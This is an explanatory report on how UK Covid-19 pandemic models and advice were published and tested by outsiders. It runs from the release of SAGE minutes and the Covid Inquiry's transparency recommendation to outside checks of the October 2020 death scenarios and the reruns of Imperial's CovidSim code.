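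On 29 May 2020, the government released the minutes of SAGE's first 34 meetings, along with papers from its sub-groups. The release came after weeks of criticism of SAGE's secrecy, according to Research Professional News' *Sage minutes reveal 'lack of urgency, need for transparency'* (2020). The meetings ran from 22 January to 7 May, so the oldest minutes were four months old. The note about the five-to-seven-day delay became public 11 weeks after SAGE had agreed it, more than two months into the first lockdown. In Research Professional News' *Details from Covid-19 expert meetings made public by government*, Whitty welcomed the release, saying that science benefits from outside review.

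In past emergencies, the UK government published SAGE's papers only once the incident was over, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. During the pandemic it published them sooner, releasing 684 SAGE papers and sets of minutes by 30 April 2021.

SAGE's minutes recorded conclusions and left out most of the argument. Ferguson remembers the meeting of 13 March as sometimes "tense and heated", and says its minutes give little sign of this. According to the minutes of 5 March, there were no scientific grounds for abandoning the attempt to contain the virus. Ferguson disagreed with that statement, but an outsider reading the minutes would not have known that SAGE was divided. He has since recommended that SAGE keep detailed minutes as well as summaries. SPI-M-O's meeting documents, unlike its consensus statements, were still not public when he gave evidence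 in 2023.

From the end of May, outsiders could read the assumptions and conclusions behind the official advice and test them roughly against public totals, but they could not inspect the line lists or fit a model to them. Sylvia Richardson, then president-elect of the Royal Statistical Society, told MPs that the lack of a central store of data had hampered statisticians' early work. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genetics research centre, complained that it was unclear which organisations held which data and how to get them.

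### What two committees of MPs found

In January 2021, the Science and Technology Committee called it "unacceptable" that modellers had received detailed public health data only from March 2020. It blamed slow data-sharing agreements, poor data flows and health and care systems that did not connect. It thought the delay had probably made decisions slower and less effective, but did not try to show that any particular decision would have been different. Its criticism on this point was mostly about the supply of data to official advisers, and less about access for everyone else.

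The committee criticised the secrecy of the government's economic advice more sharply. The Treasury said it had made no specific forecast of the effects of the restrictions, only a continuing analysis. MPs asked the government to publish the advice it had received on economic, social and wider health effects. Outside epidemiologists could at least read SAGE's papers after May 2020, but outside economists had no equivalent for the economic advice.

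In *Covid-19 and data driven decision making* (2021), the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee looked at a different group of people who needed data, the officials managing local outbreaks. They wanted test results by area, lists of people whom the government had advised to shield at home, and social and economic data. The committee found Whitehall reluctant to share detailed figures with them, even though they were running part of the response. It concluded that local leaders could not respond quickly enough as a result.

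The committee also found cases where the public had the figures but could not follow the decision. In late 2020 the government placed each area of England in a tier of restrictions using five indicators, such as the case rate among over-60s and pressure on hospitals. On 19 December it put 26 local authorities in tier 4 although their infection rates were in the same range as those in tier 2 areas. People could look up the infection rates but not how ministers had weighed them against the other indicators. Ferguson, writing as an insider, similarly complains that the government did not ask SAGE or SPI-M-O to assess the October tier system before introducing it, and did not publish the discussions that led to it.

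MPs recommended that the government share data with local areas in as much detail as possible, ideally down to individual patients, and publish the data behind any statistic that ministers quote. The Royal Statistical Society had gone further in *Our response to the PACAC inquiry on data transparency*, asking the government to publish all relevant data with any decision it justified by referring to data. In its reply, in the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Government transparency and accountability during Covid 19* (2021), the government promised to "endeavour" to publish the data behind quoted statistics. It refused to make the rules for ministers stricter, saying that they sometimes need to use emerging information. The committee wrote back that the government had not adequately addressed some of its concerns, as Civil Service World reported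 in *MPs 'not satisfied' with government's answers to Covid transparency concerns*.

### Many models, one dataset

The insiders had a serious answer to the charge that nobody was checking their work, because they were checking each other's. Several groups would answer the same question with separate models and compare results. A coding mistake in one model is unlikely to turn up in the others, so an odd result stands out. When results differed, the modellers had a reason to find out why. *Chapter 5* recommends at least three models for this. From about May 2020, SPI-M-O statistically combined estimates of R from at least three models, and often more than ten. It did not average its longer scenarios but looked at what explained the differences between them. Medley regards this comparison as a form of peer review, and says that "tell me why I'm wrong" became a catchphrase in the group.

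The modellers also had reasons for not publishing everything at once. According to Medley, many early discussions in SPI-M-O ended with a best guess, and the group did not want anyone to mistake a guess for good evidence. Journalists increased the risk of misinterpretation. When SPI-M-O considered four groups' scenarios for the winter of 2020, many news outlets concentrated on the gloomiest. Ferguson counts 15 corrections that the *Telegraph* made to articles criticising Imperial's modelling. The modellers were also short of time, and their evidence was of little use if it arrived after a decision.

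This is a better argument for a short delay than for secrecy. Medley himself writes that evidence "can and should be public", and argues for private discussion only of advice, which involves judgement about what the evidence means. A few days would have been enough to check a paper and add its caveats, but the first SAGE papers took up to four months to be published.

The internal review was also weaker than it sounds, particularly at the start. Only the larger groups could switch to Covid quickly, so in early 2020 there were few others to check their results. Ferguson says there was less criticism in SPI-M-O than there should have been. Members had little time to go through each other's analyses, and in a large meeting of exhausted people it could seem "churlish" to raise a problem that a journal's reviewer would have thought significant. If someone did raise one, the modeller could generally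 decide whether to act on it. SAGE largely left the checking of models to SPI-M-O, and every modeller on SAGE also belonged to SPI-M-O, so the same people were producing the evidence and reviewing it. *Chapter 5*, written by current and former officials with every reason to make it flattering, says that publication "greatly improved" the modelling, which suggests that the internal review had not caught everything.

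A more basic problem is that the groups were using the same data. Medley considers this essential to reaching a consensus, and he is right as far as comparing models goes. If two models fitted to one dataset disagree, the cause must lie in the models. But if they agree, that is no evidence that the data are good. On 11 March, ten excellent models fitted to the detailed line list would all have placed the epidemic about two weeks too early. The NHS hospital counts, a new source of data, corrected the error, which more models would not have done.

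Shared assumptions work the same way. Imperial later repeated the UK part of Report 9 with a much simpler model and got almost identical results, and LSHTM's separate model also gave very similar ones. This is good evidence that the answer did not come from a bug or some peculiarity of Imperial's program. It is much weaker evidence about the fatality rate, which each group had to assume. Ferguson says he could have stated explicitly in the report that the projected deaths rise and fall in exact proportion to that rate, and it would have taken one sentence. With that sentence, any reader who preferred a different fatality rate could have worked out the consequences without the data or the code. (On his figures the main conclusion, that merely slowing the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals, held even at a rate of 0.3%.)

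The summer of 2021 was a clearer example of models failing together. Imperial's projections and SPI-M-O's combined projections both suggested that the UK would pass 100,000 cases a day within a week or two, and Ferguson said on television that this was "almost inevitable". Cases peaked at a little over 60,000 a day in July, fell for two weeks and then settled at around 25,000, a long plateau that none of the groups had foreseen. Later work by SPI-M-O suggested that the Euros football tournament had temporarily increased people's contacts. Combining projections averages out the quirks of individual models but does not correct their shared assumption that behaviour will not change.

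Outsiders probably would not have caught these errors by studying the March line lists, since the insiders already knew about the blanks and were complaining about them. Access to the later, linked records would have helped more, because those were good enough to support competing analyses of vaccines and variants. In March 2020 outsiders lacked even a public statement of how many cases the official data were likely to be missing. SAGE had a rough idea by 10 March and could have published it without compromising patient confidentiality.

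### The Inquiry's recommendation and the government's reply

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, on 20 November 2025. In Recommendation 4, Hallett asks the UK government and the devolved administrations to publish technical advice on scientific, economic and social matters, along with the minutes of expert groups, "at the earliest opportunity" during any emergency that affects the whole system of government. She allows exceptions for good reasons such as commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal advice.

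The economic and social part is the most demanding, because the government already published SAGE's papers. According to an extract from the Inquiry's findings in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the process for economic and social advice was much more opaque than the process for scientific advice, and ministers kept saying that they were "following the science". This gave people the false impression that SAGE alone was behind the decisions, which may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some of its scientists received. Ferguson had made much the same point in 2023, when he called SAGE a "transparency outlier" within government.

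The UK Government (2026) replied on 25 March 2026. It agreed that clear communication with the public matters, and pointed to its emergency preparedness website and its health advice for a national power cut. It cited 2024 guidance under which SAGE papers and minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and said that the Government Office for Science would try to publish as soon as practicable. It also promised to define who is responsible for publishing technical advice in an emergency, but made no specific commitment to publish economic or social advice.

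The government's reply also widens the exceptions. Hallett's examples are fairly specific reasons for withholding a document, but the government added that sharing advice might have "unintended or harmful outcomes" when an emergency has novel features. Almost any major emergency will be novel in some way, as Covid was. The government also said that the government of the day should weigh the risks against the nature of the emergency, the maturity of the advice and public opinion. The first two have some merit, since advice about a deliberate attack might help the attacker and a half-finished estimate can mislead people. Public opinion is a much worse reason, because advice is most likely to be unpopular when it conflicts with what ministers have decided, and that is when outsiders most need to see it.

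Recommendation 4 covers advice and minutes but does not mention the data or code behind a model. Even if the government had accepted it in full, a future government could have complied without giving outsiders what they need to rerun any projection.

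## How outsiders tested UK pandemic projections

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England at a televised press conference. Before he spoke, Patrick Vallance and Chris Whitty presented slides. The third showed four curves of projected daily deaths in England over the coming winter, assuming neither policy nor behaviour changed. One curve peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day, about four times the spring peak.

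The curves were up to three weeks old. In the UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020), the source line names SPI-M-O and the week beginning 9 October, and a line in capitals labels the curves "scenarios - not predictions or forecasts". Ross Clark complained in *The Spectator* that the graph did not show where the 4,000 figure came from. That is a little unfair, but the source line named only the umbrella group, so a viewer could not learn from it which university's model had produced the figure or what the modellers had assumed. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, the government published the sources for the slides' data three days later.

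### Reading the curves with software

By then two outsiders had checked the curves. Howdon, a health economist at Leeds, and Heneghan, professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, posted their results on 2 November in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths* (2020). They realised they could test the scenarios because their first few weeks had already passed.

Howdon and Heneghan had an image of the graph but not its data, so they used Grab It!, a program that converts points on an image into values. The user marks known points on the axes, and the program calculates the value of any other point from its position. They read off each curve's value for 1 November and compared it with the deaths on the government's public website, which were averaging just over 200 a day. The last column below uses Clark's figure of 214 for the seven-day average.

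| Modelling group | Deaths on 1 November, read off the graph | Multiple of the actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| Imperial College London | 486 | 2.3 |
| LSHTM | 266 | 1.2 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1.1 |

This method is crude because the graph ran from mid-October to the end of June, so one day took up less than half a percent of its width and a reading can easily be a day or two out. If a curve doubles every week, a two-day error changes the reading by about a fifth. An error of that size makes the difference between Warwick's 234 and the true figure uncertain, but it is far too small to explain the Cambridge result. Vallance gave the same verdict when MPs questioned him on 3 November. According to the transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease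 Outbreaks* (2020), he said that two of the curves were "there or thereabouts" and the other two were above the real data.

Howdon and Heneghan also looked at the forecasts the Cambridge group published weekly. On 12 October the group forecast 588 deaths for 30 October. On 21 October it forecast 324 for 31 October, and on 28 October it forecast 241 for 5 November. Anyone could have seen before the press conference that the group had become much less pessimistic. The BBC made the same complaint in *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*, reporting that the briefing had not used the updated, lower estimate.

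In mid-October the same group forecast 588 deaths for 30 October and had a scenario of about 1,000 for 1 November. These figures are consistent only if deaths were doubling in less than three days, and they were doubling far more slowly than that. The group had probably set up the scenario differently from the forecast, but the graph doesn't show how.

### What the check could not establish

Howdon and Heneghan could tell that two of the curves were too high but not why, and they called for a check against the raw data. SPI-M-O's list of assumptions would have helped. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) explains that four groups ran the scenarios between 9 and 19 October to help plan for a bad winter. Each group started with R between 1.3 and 1.5 and raised transmission by about 10% from November to January to allow for winter. None included the local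 tiers of restrictions that began in mid-October, and all assumed that infection gives complete and permanent immunity.

Most of these assumptions cannot explain an error that was already visible on 1 November. The winter increase had not started, and the tiers were less than three weeks old. Most people who died by 1 November had caught the virus before the tiers could make much difference. SPI-M-O wrote that past infections determine much of what happens over the first three weeks. The Cambridge model therefore probably began with too many infections, too high a death rate or an epidemic that was already growing too fast. To find out which, an outsider would need the group's starting values, and probably the data it had fitted them to.

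The same reasoning weakens the objection that nobody can fairly score a scenario. The first two or three weeks of a scenario hardly depend on what the government does next, so they amount to a forecast even when they are labelled a scenario. The objection does hold for the December peak, because the lockdown changed the conditions.

SPI-M-O's *Preparatory analysis long term scenarios* (2020), which contains the assumptions, is dated 31 October, but the government's web page gives its publication date as 27 November, in the last week of a four-week lockdown. Some of the same material may have come out earlier, since Vallance told MPs on 3 November that he hoped to release documents that day.

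### Vallance's defence

Vallance told MPs that the four curves were preliminary work towards a new "reasonable worst-case scenario", the pessimistic case officials use for planning. He called the Cambridge curve an outlier and regretted any confusion, but did not accept that it was discredited. He pointed people instead to the next two slides, which showed SPI-M-O's six-week projections of hospital admissions and deaths. These projections combined all the groups' models and had tracked events closely over the previous month. Neil Ferguson described the scenarios similarly in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street* press conference. He added that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days, even allowing for the tiers.

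The lockdown was easier to defend than the slide. Whitty said he relied mainly on what had already happened. English hospitals had 536 Covid patients on 7 September, over 2,500 at the start of October and more than 10,000 by 3 November. Two more doublings would have taken them to 40,000, which can be worked out without a model. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had told the press he was disappointed to see the graph, still thought the situation called for "radical action", according to the BBC.

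The slide is harder to defend. Whitty said he had never used anything beyond six weeks with any minister. Jeremy Hunt, who chaired the Health and Social Care Committee, asked why the advisers had thought the graph reliable enough for the public but not for ministers, and Vallance replied that the Prime Minister had seen it too. Hunt also found an inconsistency that anyone could have spotted by comparing the slides. The scenarios had deaths peaking at two to four times the spring level around the end of December, but the next slide had admissions in early December only about 25% above the spring peak. Vallance answered that the timescales were different. They differed by a few weeks, which at that autumn's growth rates was enough time for one doubling but not two.

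### An error in the better slides

On the day of the hearing, the government reissued the two slides that Vallance had told MPs to trust. SPI-M-O's projections had an error in their interquartile range, which should contain the middle half of likely outcomes. The Inverness Courier's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* compared the two versions. The top of the range for 8 December fell from nearly 9,000 to just over 6,000 daily admissions, and from more than 1,400 to about 1,000 daily deaths. The central projections stayed at just over 4,000 admissions and just under 800 deaths. In The Independent's *Coronavirus*, a Downing Street spokesperson called the error a plotting mistake and said the underlying analysis was sound.

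The correction mattered because the original slide put the top of the range well above the spring peak of almost 1,000 deaths, while the corrected one put it at about that level. Howdon and Heneghan found the fault in the slide that Vallance told people to discount, but their method could not have caught this error, which was in the slides he recommended. The wrong values were for December, so there were no deaths to compare them with, and a reader cannot spot a miscalculated percentile from a picture. An outsider with the file of projected values could have recalculated the range in minutes.

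SPI-M-O (2020) did publish some evidence of how its projections had performed, in an explanatory paper that plotted earlier six-week projections against the admissions and deaths that followed. This was a proper check against outcomes, and an outsider could repeat it from the published charts. But it covered only a short period, and the charts used a logarithmic scale, on which a twofold miss can look small.

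### The regulator's letter

On 5 November, the day the lockdown began, the official statistics regulator intervened. Ed Humpherson (2020), head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to Vallance, Whitty and the chief statisticians of the devolved governments. He set out three rules:

- When governments use data publicly, they should publish the data or their sources alongside the briefing.
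- When they refer to a model, particularly to support a major decision, they should publish its outputs, methods and key assumptions at the same time.
- When they justify a key decision with statistics or internal management figures, they should make the underlying data available.

The second rule would have covered almost everything Howdon and Heneghan lacked. Like the Inquiry's later Recommendation 4, it does not mention code or input data.

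Vallance agreed with the principle in his reply the next day, *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (Vallance, 2020). He pointed out that SAGE was publishing its papers weekly and had released over 400 items, but explained that his office did not own the data, which could cause delays. He and Whitty had given MPs much the same answer on 3 November, saying that the models' assumptions had to come from the university groups, that the testing data were not Whitty's to release, and that the worst-case scenario belonged to a Cabinet Office secretariat. Each statement may well have been true, but together they meant that the people presenting the figures could not promise to publish the data and assumptions behind them.

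MPs were due to vote on the lockdown on 4 November. Andrew Griffith, an MP, asked whether the assumptions would be public by then, and Vallance could not say. Whitty (2020) later wrote to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the government had published detailed epidemiological data and projection models on the 4th, before the debate. An MP who wanted an independent opinion on them had a few hours at most. The committee afterwards asked the government to publish SAGE's advice within two months of SAGE giving it or of the policy decision, whichever came later. For this lockdown, that deadline would have fallen about a month after the restrictions ended.

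The regulator also could not say whether the 4,000 figure was sound. Humpherson (2023) told the Covid Inquiry in his statement that his office has no formal role in auditing models or judging their predictions. It could ask for the material to be made public, but others had to check it.

The government could easily have published the values behind the four curves and a page of assumptions, since none of this was confidential. If it had done so on 31 October, outsiders could have checked the projections that evening and MPs would have had the results well before they voted. Confidential data would have helped only to explain why the Cambridge model started too high. Given the hospital figures, the lockdown would probably have gone ahead anyway, but the government would have had to argue for it without the projection of 4,000 deaths a day.

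### July 2021

The next test came in July 2021, when the government planned to lift most of England's remaining restrictions on the 19th. SPI-M-O's modellers estimated that daily hospital admissions would then peak at between 100 and 10,000. They peaked at about 1,000.

The main critique of this estimate is *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell, 2024), published in *Global Epidemiology*. Streicher and Broadbent work in the philosophy of epidemiology, but Joel Hellewell had been a member of LSHTM's modelling team, so the critique did not come entirely from outside. They accept that the outcome fell inside the range but argue that the range was useless, since nobody can plan for both 100 and 10,000 admissions. They say that preparing for the upper limit, as SAGE advised, would have meant 9,000 beds too many. The excess would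 probably have been larger, because the figures are for admissions per day and most patients stay for several days.

Streicher and colleagues also criticise a statement that the number of infected people would "almost certainly remain extremely high" for the rest of the summer. Instead, cases settled into the long plateau that the modelling groups had not foreseen, at what the paper puts at about 30,000 a day. Streicher and colleagues concede that "extremely high" is vague. A defender could say that 30,000 cases a day is extremely high, and the statement includes no definition that would settle the argument.

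Their best point is that actual admissions, when they drew them over SPI-M-O's graph, were above the upper limit of the projected range until about the end of July. The range was too narrow for the weeks when the modellers already had data on many of the infections, and it included the actual figures only once it had become very wide. As with the October slide, the opening weeks were the part that anyone could fairly score, and the projections for them were wrong, though this time they were too low.

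The range of projections depended largely on how people would behave once the rules were lifted, and in early July nobody had data on that, so better access would not have narrowed the range much. Access would have been more useful for explaining why the projections were wrong early on. Outsiders could see the error in public admissions figures but could not trace its cause.

### December 2021

In December 2021, soon after Omicron was first identified in the UK, SPI-M-O estimated that without measures beyond the existing "Plan B" rules, daily hospital admissions in England would peak at 3,000 to 10,000 and daily deaths at 600 to 6,000. The government did not tighten the rules. Deaths peaked at a seven-day average of 202 a day, about a third of the lowest projection. Streicher and colleagues put the share of hospital patients who died at 10%, which, combined with that peak in deaths, implies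 a peak of about 2,000 admissions a day.

They count this as a failed forecast because they think a scenario should be judged as a forecast once its condition is met. The modellers projected what would happen if the government kept Plan B, and the government kept it, but the outcome was different. They also reject the defence that the ranges showed only worst cases. If the upper limits were worst cases, the likely outcome should have been within the range, but the actual outcome was below it.

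Two of the modellers involved, Keeling and Dyson, give a different account in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (2024), which re-examines their Warwick group's work. They estimated how quickly Omicron was replacing the Delta variant using a common laboratory test that failed to detect one gene in Omicron samples. Omicron's growth rate was about 0.4 per day higher than Delta's until about 13 December, when the difference fell to about 0.2 in all seven NHS regions at almost the same time. Keeling and Dyson interpret this as people across the country suddenly becoming more cautious. In a simple version of their model, the slowdown cuts peak daily new infections from 4.4% of the population to 1.9%.

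The policy matched the scenario, but people's behaviour did not. It is therefore unfair to treat the range as a prediction of how the public would behave. But a minister deciding whether to tighten the rules wants to know what will happen if they stay the same, and that depends partly on how people frightened by the news behave. Modellers cannot answer that question with a scenario that holds behaviour fixed, however carefully they label it.

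Behaviour also explains only some of the error. The bottom of SPI-M-O's ranges was 3,000 admissions and 600 deaths, which implies that 20% of admitted patients would die. There were actually about 2,000 admissions, and 10% of patients died. SPI-M-O's lowest figure for deaths was therefore three times the actual number, because its figure for admissions was 1.5 times the actual number and its death rate was double the actual rate. Caution at Christmas can reduce admissions, but it has much less effect on the share of hospital patients who die.

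Streicher and colleagues divide the top of the range for deaths, 6,000 a day, by the top of the range for admissions, 10,000 a day, and get 60%. That is well above the share in the first wave (43%), the Alpha wave (32%) and the Delta wave (16%). An outsider could have done this calculation on the day of publication. But the 60% may not describe any single model run, because the two ranges may have come from different sets of runs. According to Keeling and Dyson, Warwick's most pessimistic assumptions gave about 25,000 admissions a day. At Delta's 16%, that would mean 4,000 deaths a day, which is well within the published range for deaths, although the admissions are far above the published range. A table of admissions and deaths for each run would have shown whether the two ranges came from the same runs, without including any patient data.

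### What better access could have done about Omicron

The insiders could not have predicted the peak in December with the data they had. Keeling and Dyson refitted their model to data up to successive dates, and most of its projections captured the true peak only with data up to 11 January 2022, when the peak had more or less arrived. This test used complete records, whereas the modellers had no new data from 18 December to 5 January because of the holidays.

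Confidential British records did not settle how severe Omicron was either. At SAGE's meeting on 23 December, Imperial presented an estimate from UK data that Omicron was 65% to 89% as severe as Delta. An analysis from South Africa, presented at the same meeting, put the risk of hospital admission at 20% of Delta's. Keeling and Dyson's later fits suggest Omicron was about half as severe as Delta. An outsider with every file that Imperial had would probably also have overestimated Omicron's severity.

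Streicher did better using only public data from another country. He took the peak in recorded deaths in Gauteng, a South African province where the Omicron wave had already peaked, and multiplied it by 2.4 because officials there missed many deaths outside hospital. On 19 December he posted a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the UK, equivalent to 295 for England. The actual peak was about a third lower. This is one successful estimate, reported by the person who made it, and a worst case is meant to be higher than the outcome. It also relied on Britain resembling Gauteng, which SAGE had reasonable grounds to doubt. Still, his worst case was half SPI-M-O's lowest figure.

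Streicher and colleagues conclude that SAGE relied too heavily on mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, and should have run simple statistical models beside them. South Africa's own modelling consortium made poor early forecasts and declined to make model-based projections for the second wave. It later combined both kinds of model and, they say, did much better than SAGE on Omicron. They do not score the two groups' projections side by side, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

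The paper also criticises SAGE's modellers for never rerunning their July models, in the months before December, with people's actual movements as an input to check whether the admissions came out right. If they did, the original error was mostly about behaviour. Otherwise something else in the models was wrong, and the modellers had five months to find it before Omicron. An outsider could have run the same test only with working models and the confidential data behind them. The published results were enough to show only that the July curves had started too low.

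## What happened when Imperial College's model code was opened

In April 2020 Imperial College London published the code of CovidSim, the pandemic model behind its Report 9 of 16 March. Over the following months, scientists elsewhere reran the model and changed its settings. The most damaging criticism of Imperial's work, however, came from a statistician who wrote his own versions of two of its other models.

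### What CovidSim simulates

CovidSim simulates the spread of a virus through an artificial country. As Ferguson describes it, the program divides Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people whose ages, households and workplaces match census data. Each person belongs to a household and to a school, university or workplace. People travel between squares according to a gravity model fitted by Imperial to commuting data, in which nearby, populous places attract the most trips. Random numbers determine who infects whom, and whether an infected person recovers at home, goes to hospital, needs intensive care or dies.

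Simpler, compartmental models only count how many people are susceptible, infected or recovered, so they represent every policy as a cut in the average number of contacts. CovidSim can simulate the effects of specific policies, such as closing schools or quarantining the households of sick people, but it needs many settings and a lot of computing.

### What Report 9 concluded

Report 9 compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic while R stays above 1, with suppression, which pushes R below 1. The model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if no measures were taken. Under mitigation, it projected that hospitals would still face several times more patients than they could treat, so Ferguson's team concluded that suppression was the "only viable strategy". The most intensive policy they modelled closed schools and universities, isolated sick people and their households, and cut workplace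 contacts by 25% and social contacts outside home and work by 75%. Ferguson says this policy was closer to what the government announced between 16 and 20 March than to the lockdown of 23 March.

Nobody needed CovidSim to check the figure of 510,000. Suppose a share z of the population catches the virus in the end, and each infected person has enough contact with R₀ others to infect them (R₀ is R when nobody is immune). Everyone then receives R₀z infectious contacts on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−R₀z). So:

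z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

Report 9's main value for R₀ was 2.4, which gives z = 0.88. Great Britain had about 64.5 million people, so 56.7 million would catch the virus. At the report's fatality rate of 0.9%, 510,000 of them would die. This matches Report 9 more closely than one would expect from a formula that assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But it helps explain why the simpler model that Imperial later used, together with calculations of this kind, matched Report 9's UK results so closely. Ferguson says the team could equally have used a simpler model from the start, and chose CovidSim because all its earlier policy work for SAGE had used it.

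### Why the code came out late

Imperial published the report without the code because the code was not fit to release. Ferguson wrote on Twitter that month that it was thousands of undocumented lines in the programming language C, which he had begun more than 13 years earlier to study flu pandemics. After the report came out, Microsoft and the code-sharing company GitHub helped his team break the code into manageable parts. The tidied version went online in April, after England had entered lockdown on 24 March, and the settings and scripts for reproducing Report 9 were online by the end of May.

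How much that delay mattered depends on how much Report 9 influenced the decision to lock down. The University of Cambridge says the report is widely cited as a main reason for the lockdown. But according to *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025), Dominic Cummings, then Boris Johnson's chief adviser, told the Covid Inquiry that the report had almost no influence on the decision.

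Meanwhile, others imitated the model. Researchers at Uppsala University wrote their own simulation to study policy in Sweden, and Ferguson has had to explain that it was not "the Imperial model" because it used neither Imperial's code nor its parameter files.

Software engineers who read the published code complained in newspapers and on blogs that it was hard to follow, had too few tests, and could give different results when run twice with the same settings. The last complaint was accurate. Any simulation that uses random numbers will vary, but programmers expect the same starting numbers, or seeds, to give the same result, because otherwise they can't tell a new bug from chance. In CovidSim, several processors worked at once on the network linking households to schools and workplaces, and the result could depend on which finished first. Imperial later gave that step to a single processor.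 The flaw made mistakes harder to find and added noise, but it didn't push the average result up or down.

John Carmack, a well-known video game developer, helped clean up the code for a few weeks. He reported that it did better in automatic analysis than much modern code, and that the bugs he found were generally in parts the program was not using. Imperial chose to publish his assessment, so it is not neutral evidence, but he had read the code more closely than most of its critics.

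The code was not easy to use once it was open. Ferguson's group at Imperial, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, warned on the project's page that documentation was sparse and that the team could not support users because everyone was working on the pandemic. A run for the whole UK needed about 20 gigabytes of memory.

### The rerun

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, carried out the best-known rerun. He had co-founded Codecheck, a service in which a reviewer runs a paper's code and certifies whether it reproduces the published results. Codecheck issued his certificate for Report 9 on 29 May (CODECHECK 2020).

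Eglen ran the scripts, and his output was identical to files that Ferguson had generated from the same public code. His results differed slightly from those in Report 9 itself, mostly by under 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences. The program now produced the same result every time. Each figure was an average of ten runs, whereas Report 9 had relied on a single simulation. Imperial had also changed the population files.

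A model can be hard to open completely when it relies on closed data. For Report 9, Imperial had placed its simulated people using LandScan, a closed dataset of where people live. The public version uses WorldPop, an open dataset. According to the notes in the project's repository, users should therefore expect results close to the originals but not identical. To find out how much of the 5% came from the change in population data, an outsider would have to obtain LandScan and run the model with each dataset.

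Strictly speaking, this was not a rerun, because both the code and the data differed slightly from the originals. It was still a good enough test of Report 9's main claim, since a 5% difference hardly matters when hospitals face many times more patients than they can hold. Passing was also an achievement, because many published models fail such a test. But as the University of Cambridge pointed out, Eglen did not review the model's epidemiology.

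### Changing the settings

Four physicists at the University of Edinburgh ran the public code themselves and confirmed the main projections (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020). They posted the first version of their study, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, in June 2020, and the *BMJ* later published it. Without a vaccine, no mitigation strategy brought predicted deaths below 200,000.

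They also compared the model with what had happened since March and found that it would have forecast the data well with an R₀ of about 3.5. Report 9 had used values from 2 to 2.6. Ferguson's team later estimated 2.8 to 3 from hospital data.

Under the formula above, raising R₀ from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the share of people who eventually catch the virus from 88% to 97%, so deaths in an uncontrolled epidemic rise by only about a tenth. The change matters more for suppression, which requires cutting transmission by 1 − 1/R₀, or 58% at an R₀ of 2.4 and 71% at 3.5. Ferguson concedes that with the higher value, only the most intensive policy in Report 9 could be expected to bring R below 1.

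According to Scheuber's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections*, Graeme Ackland, who led the Edinburgh work, wrote that with hindsight the Imperial model had proved "remarkably accurate". That is a fair description of the program, but it overstates the forecast's accuracy, because the Edinburgh team chose the better R₀ after seeing the data.

Their most surprising result was that, in the model, adding school closures to other mitigation measures lowered the peak in intensive care but could increase total deaths. With schools shut, fewer young people caught the virus and became immune, so when the measures ended, a later wave reached more old people, who were far more likely to die. Ministers would have had good reason to discuss this in March, and outsiders could explore it once they could switch each measure on and off.

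Ferguson says that his team had too little time and too slow a program to test many assumptions before publishing Report 9. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues later tested them in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021). From CovidSim's 940 parameters, they picked the 19 that affected the results most, varied them together and measured how much of the spread in predicted deaths came from each. About two-thirds came from three parameters: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and how far social distancing reduces contacts. The last two depend on how people behave, which modellers could only guess at in March 2020. The model could amplify uncertainty in its inputs up to threefold in its output. Even allowing for this uncertainty, it fitted the observed deaths poorly, which suggested that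 uncertain parameters were not its only problem.

### Letting R change on any day

The most important outside challenge concerned when infections began to fall. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh who was not part of Ackland's group, estimated this from daily deaths. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2020) models the expected deaths on any day as the sum of fatal infections on earlier days, each multiplied by the chance that the illness takes that many days to kill. Many infection curves fit the deaths equally well, including absurd ones that swing up and down every day, so Wood required the curve to be smooth and used the data to determine how smooth.

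Almost everything he used was public. He took deaths by exact date from the Office for National Statistics, NHS England and the Swedish health agency, and the time from symptoms to death from three published studies with 99 patients in all. He also obtained access, under strict conditions, to English hospital records of how long fatal illnesses lasted, and they agreed with the published studies. He later found a graph in a public report, covering 24,421 patients, that also agreed with them.

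Wood estimated that fatal infections in the UK peaked around 20 March 2020 and were falling substantially before the lockdown took effect on the 24th. He had reached the same result by early May. Fatal infections in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, seem to have peaked a day or two later.

Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial had concluded the opposite in *Nature* in June 2020, using data on deaths in 11 European countries. In their model, R could change only on days when a government introduced a measure, and not at all after lockdown. Their statistical method favoured a few large changes over several small ones. They also gave every measure except lockdown the same effect in every country.

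Wood kept Imperial's equation for how infections generate new infections but let R follow a smooth curve. With this change, the model estimated that infections in England fell before lockdown, as his own model had. Wood and colleagues have since reported that using the exact dates of death, instead of the dates on which officials reported them, can have the same effect.

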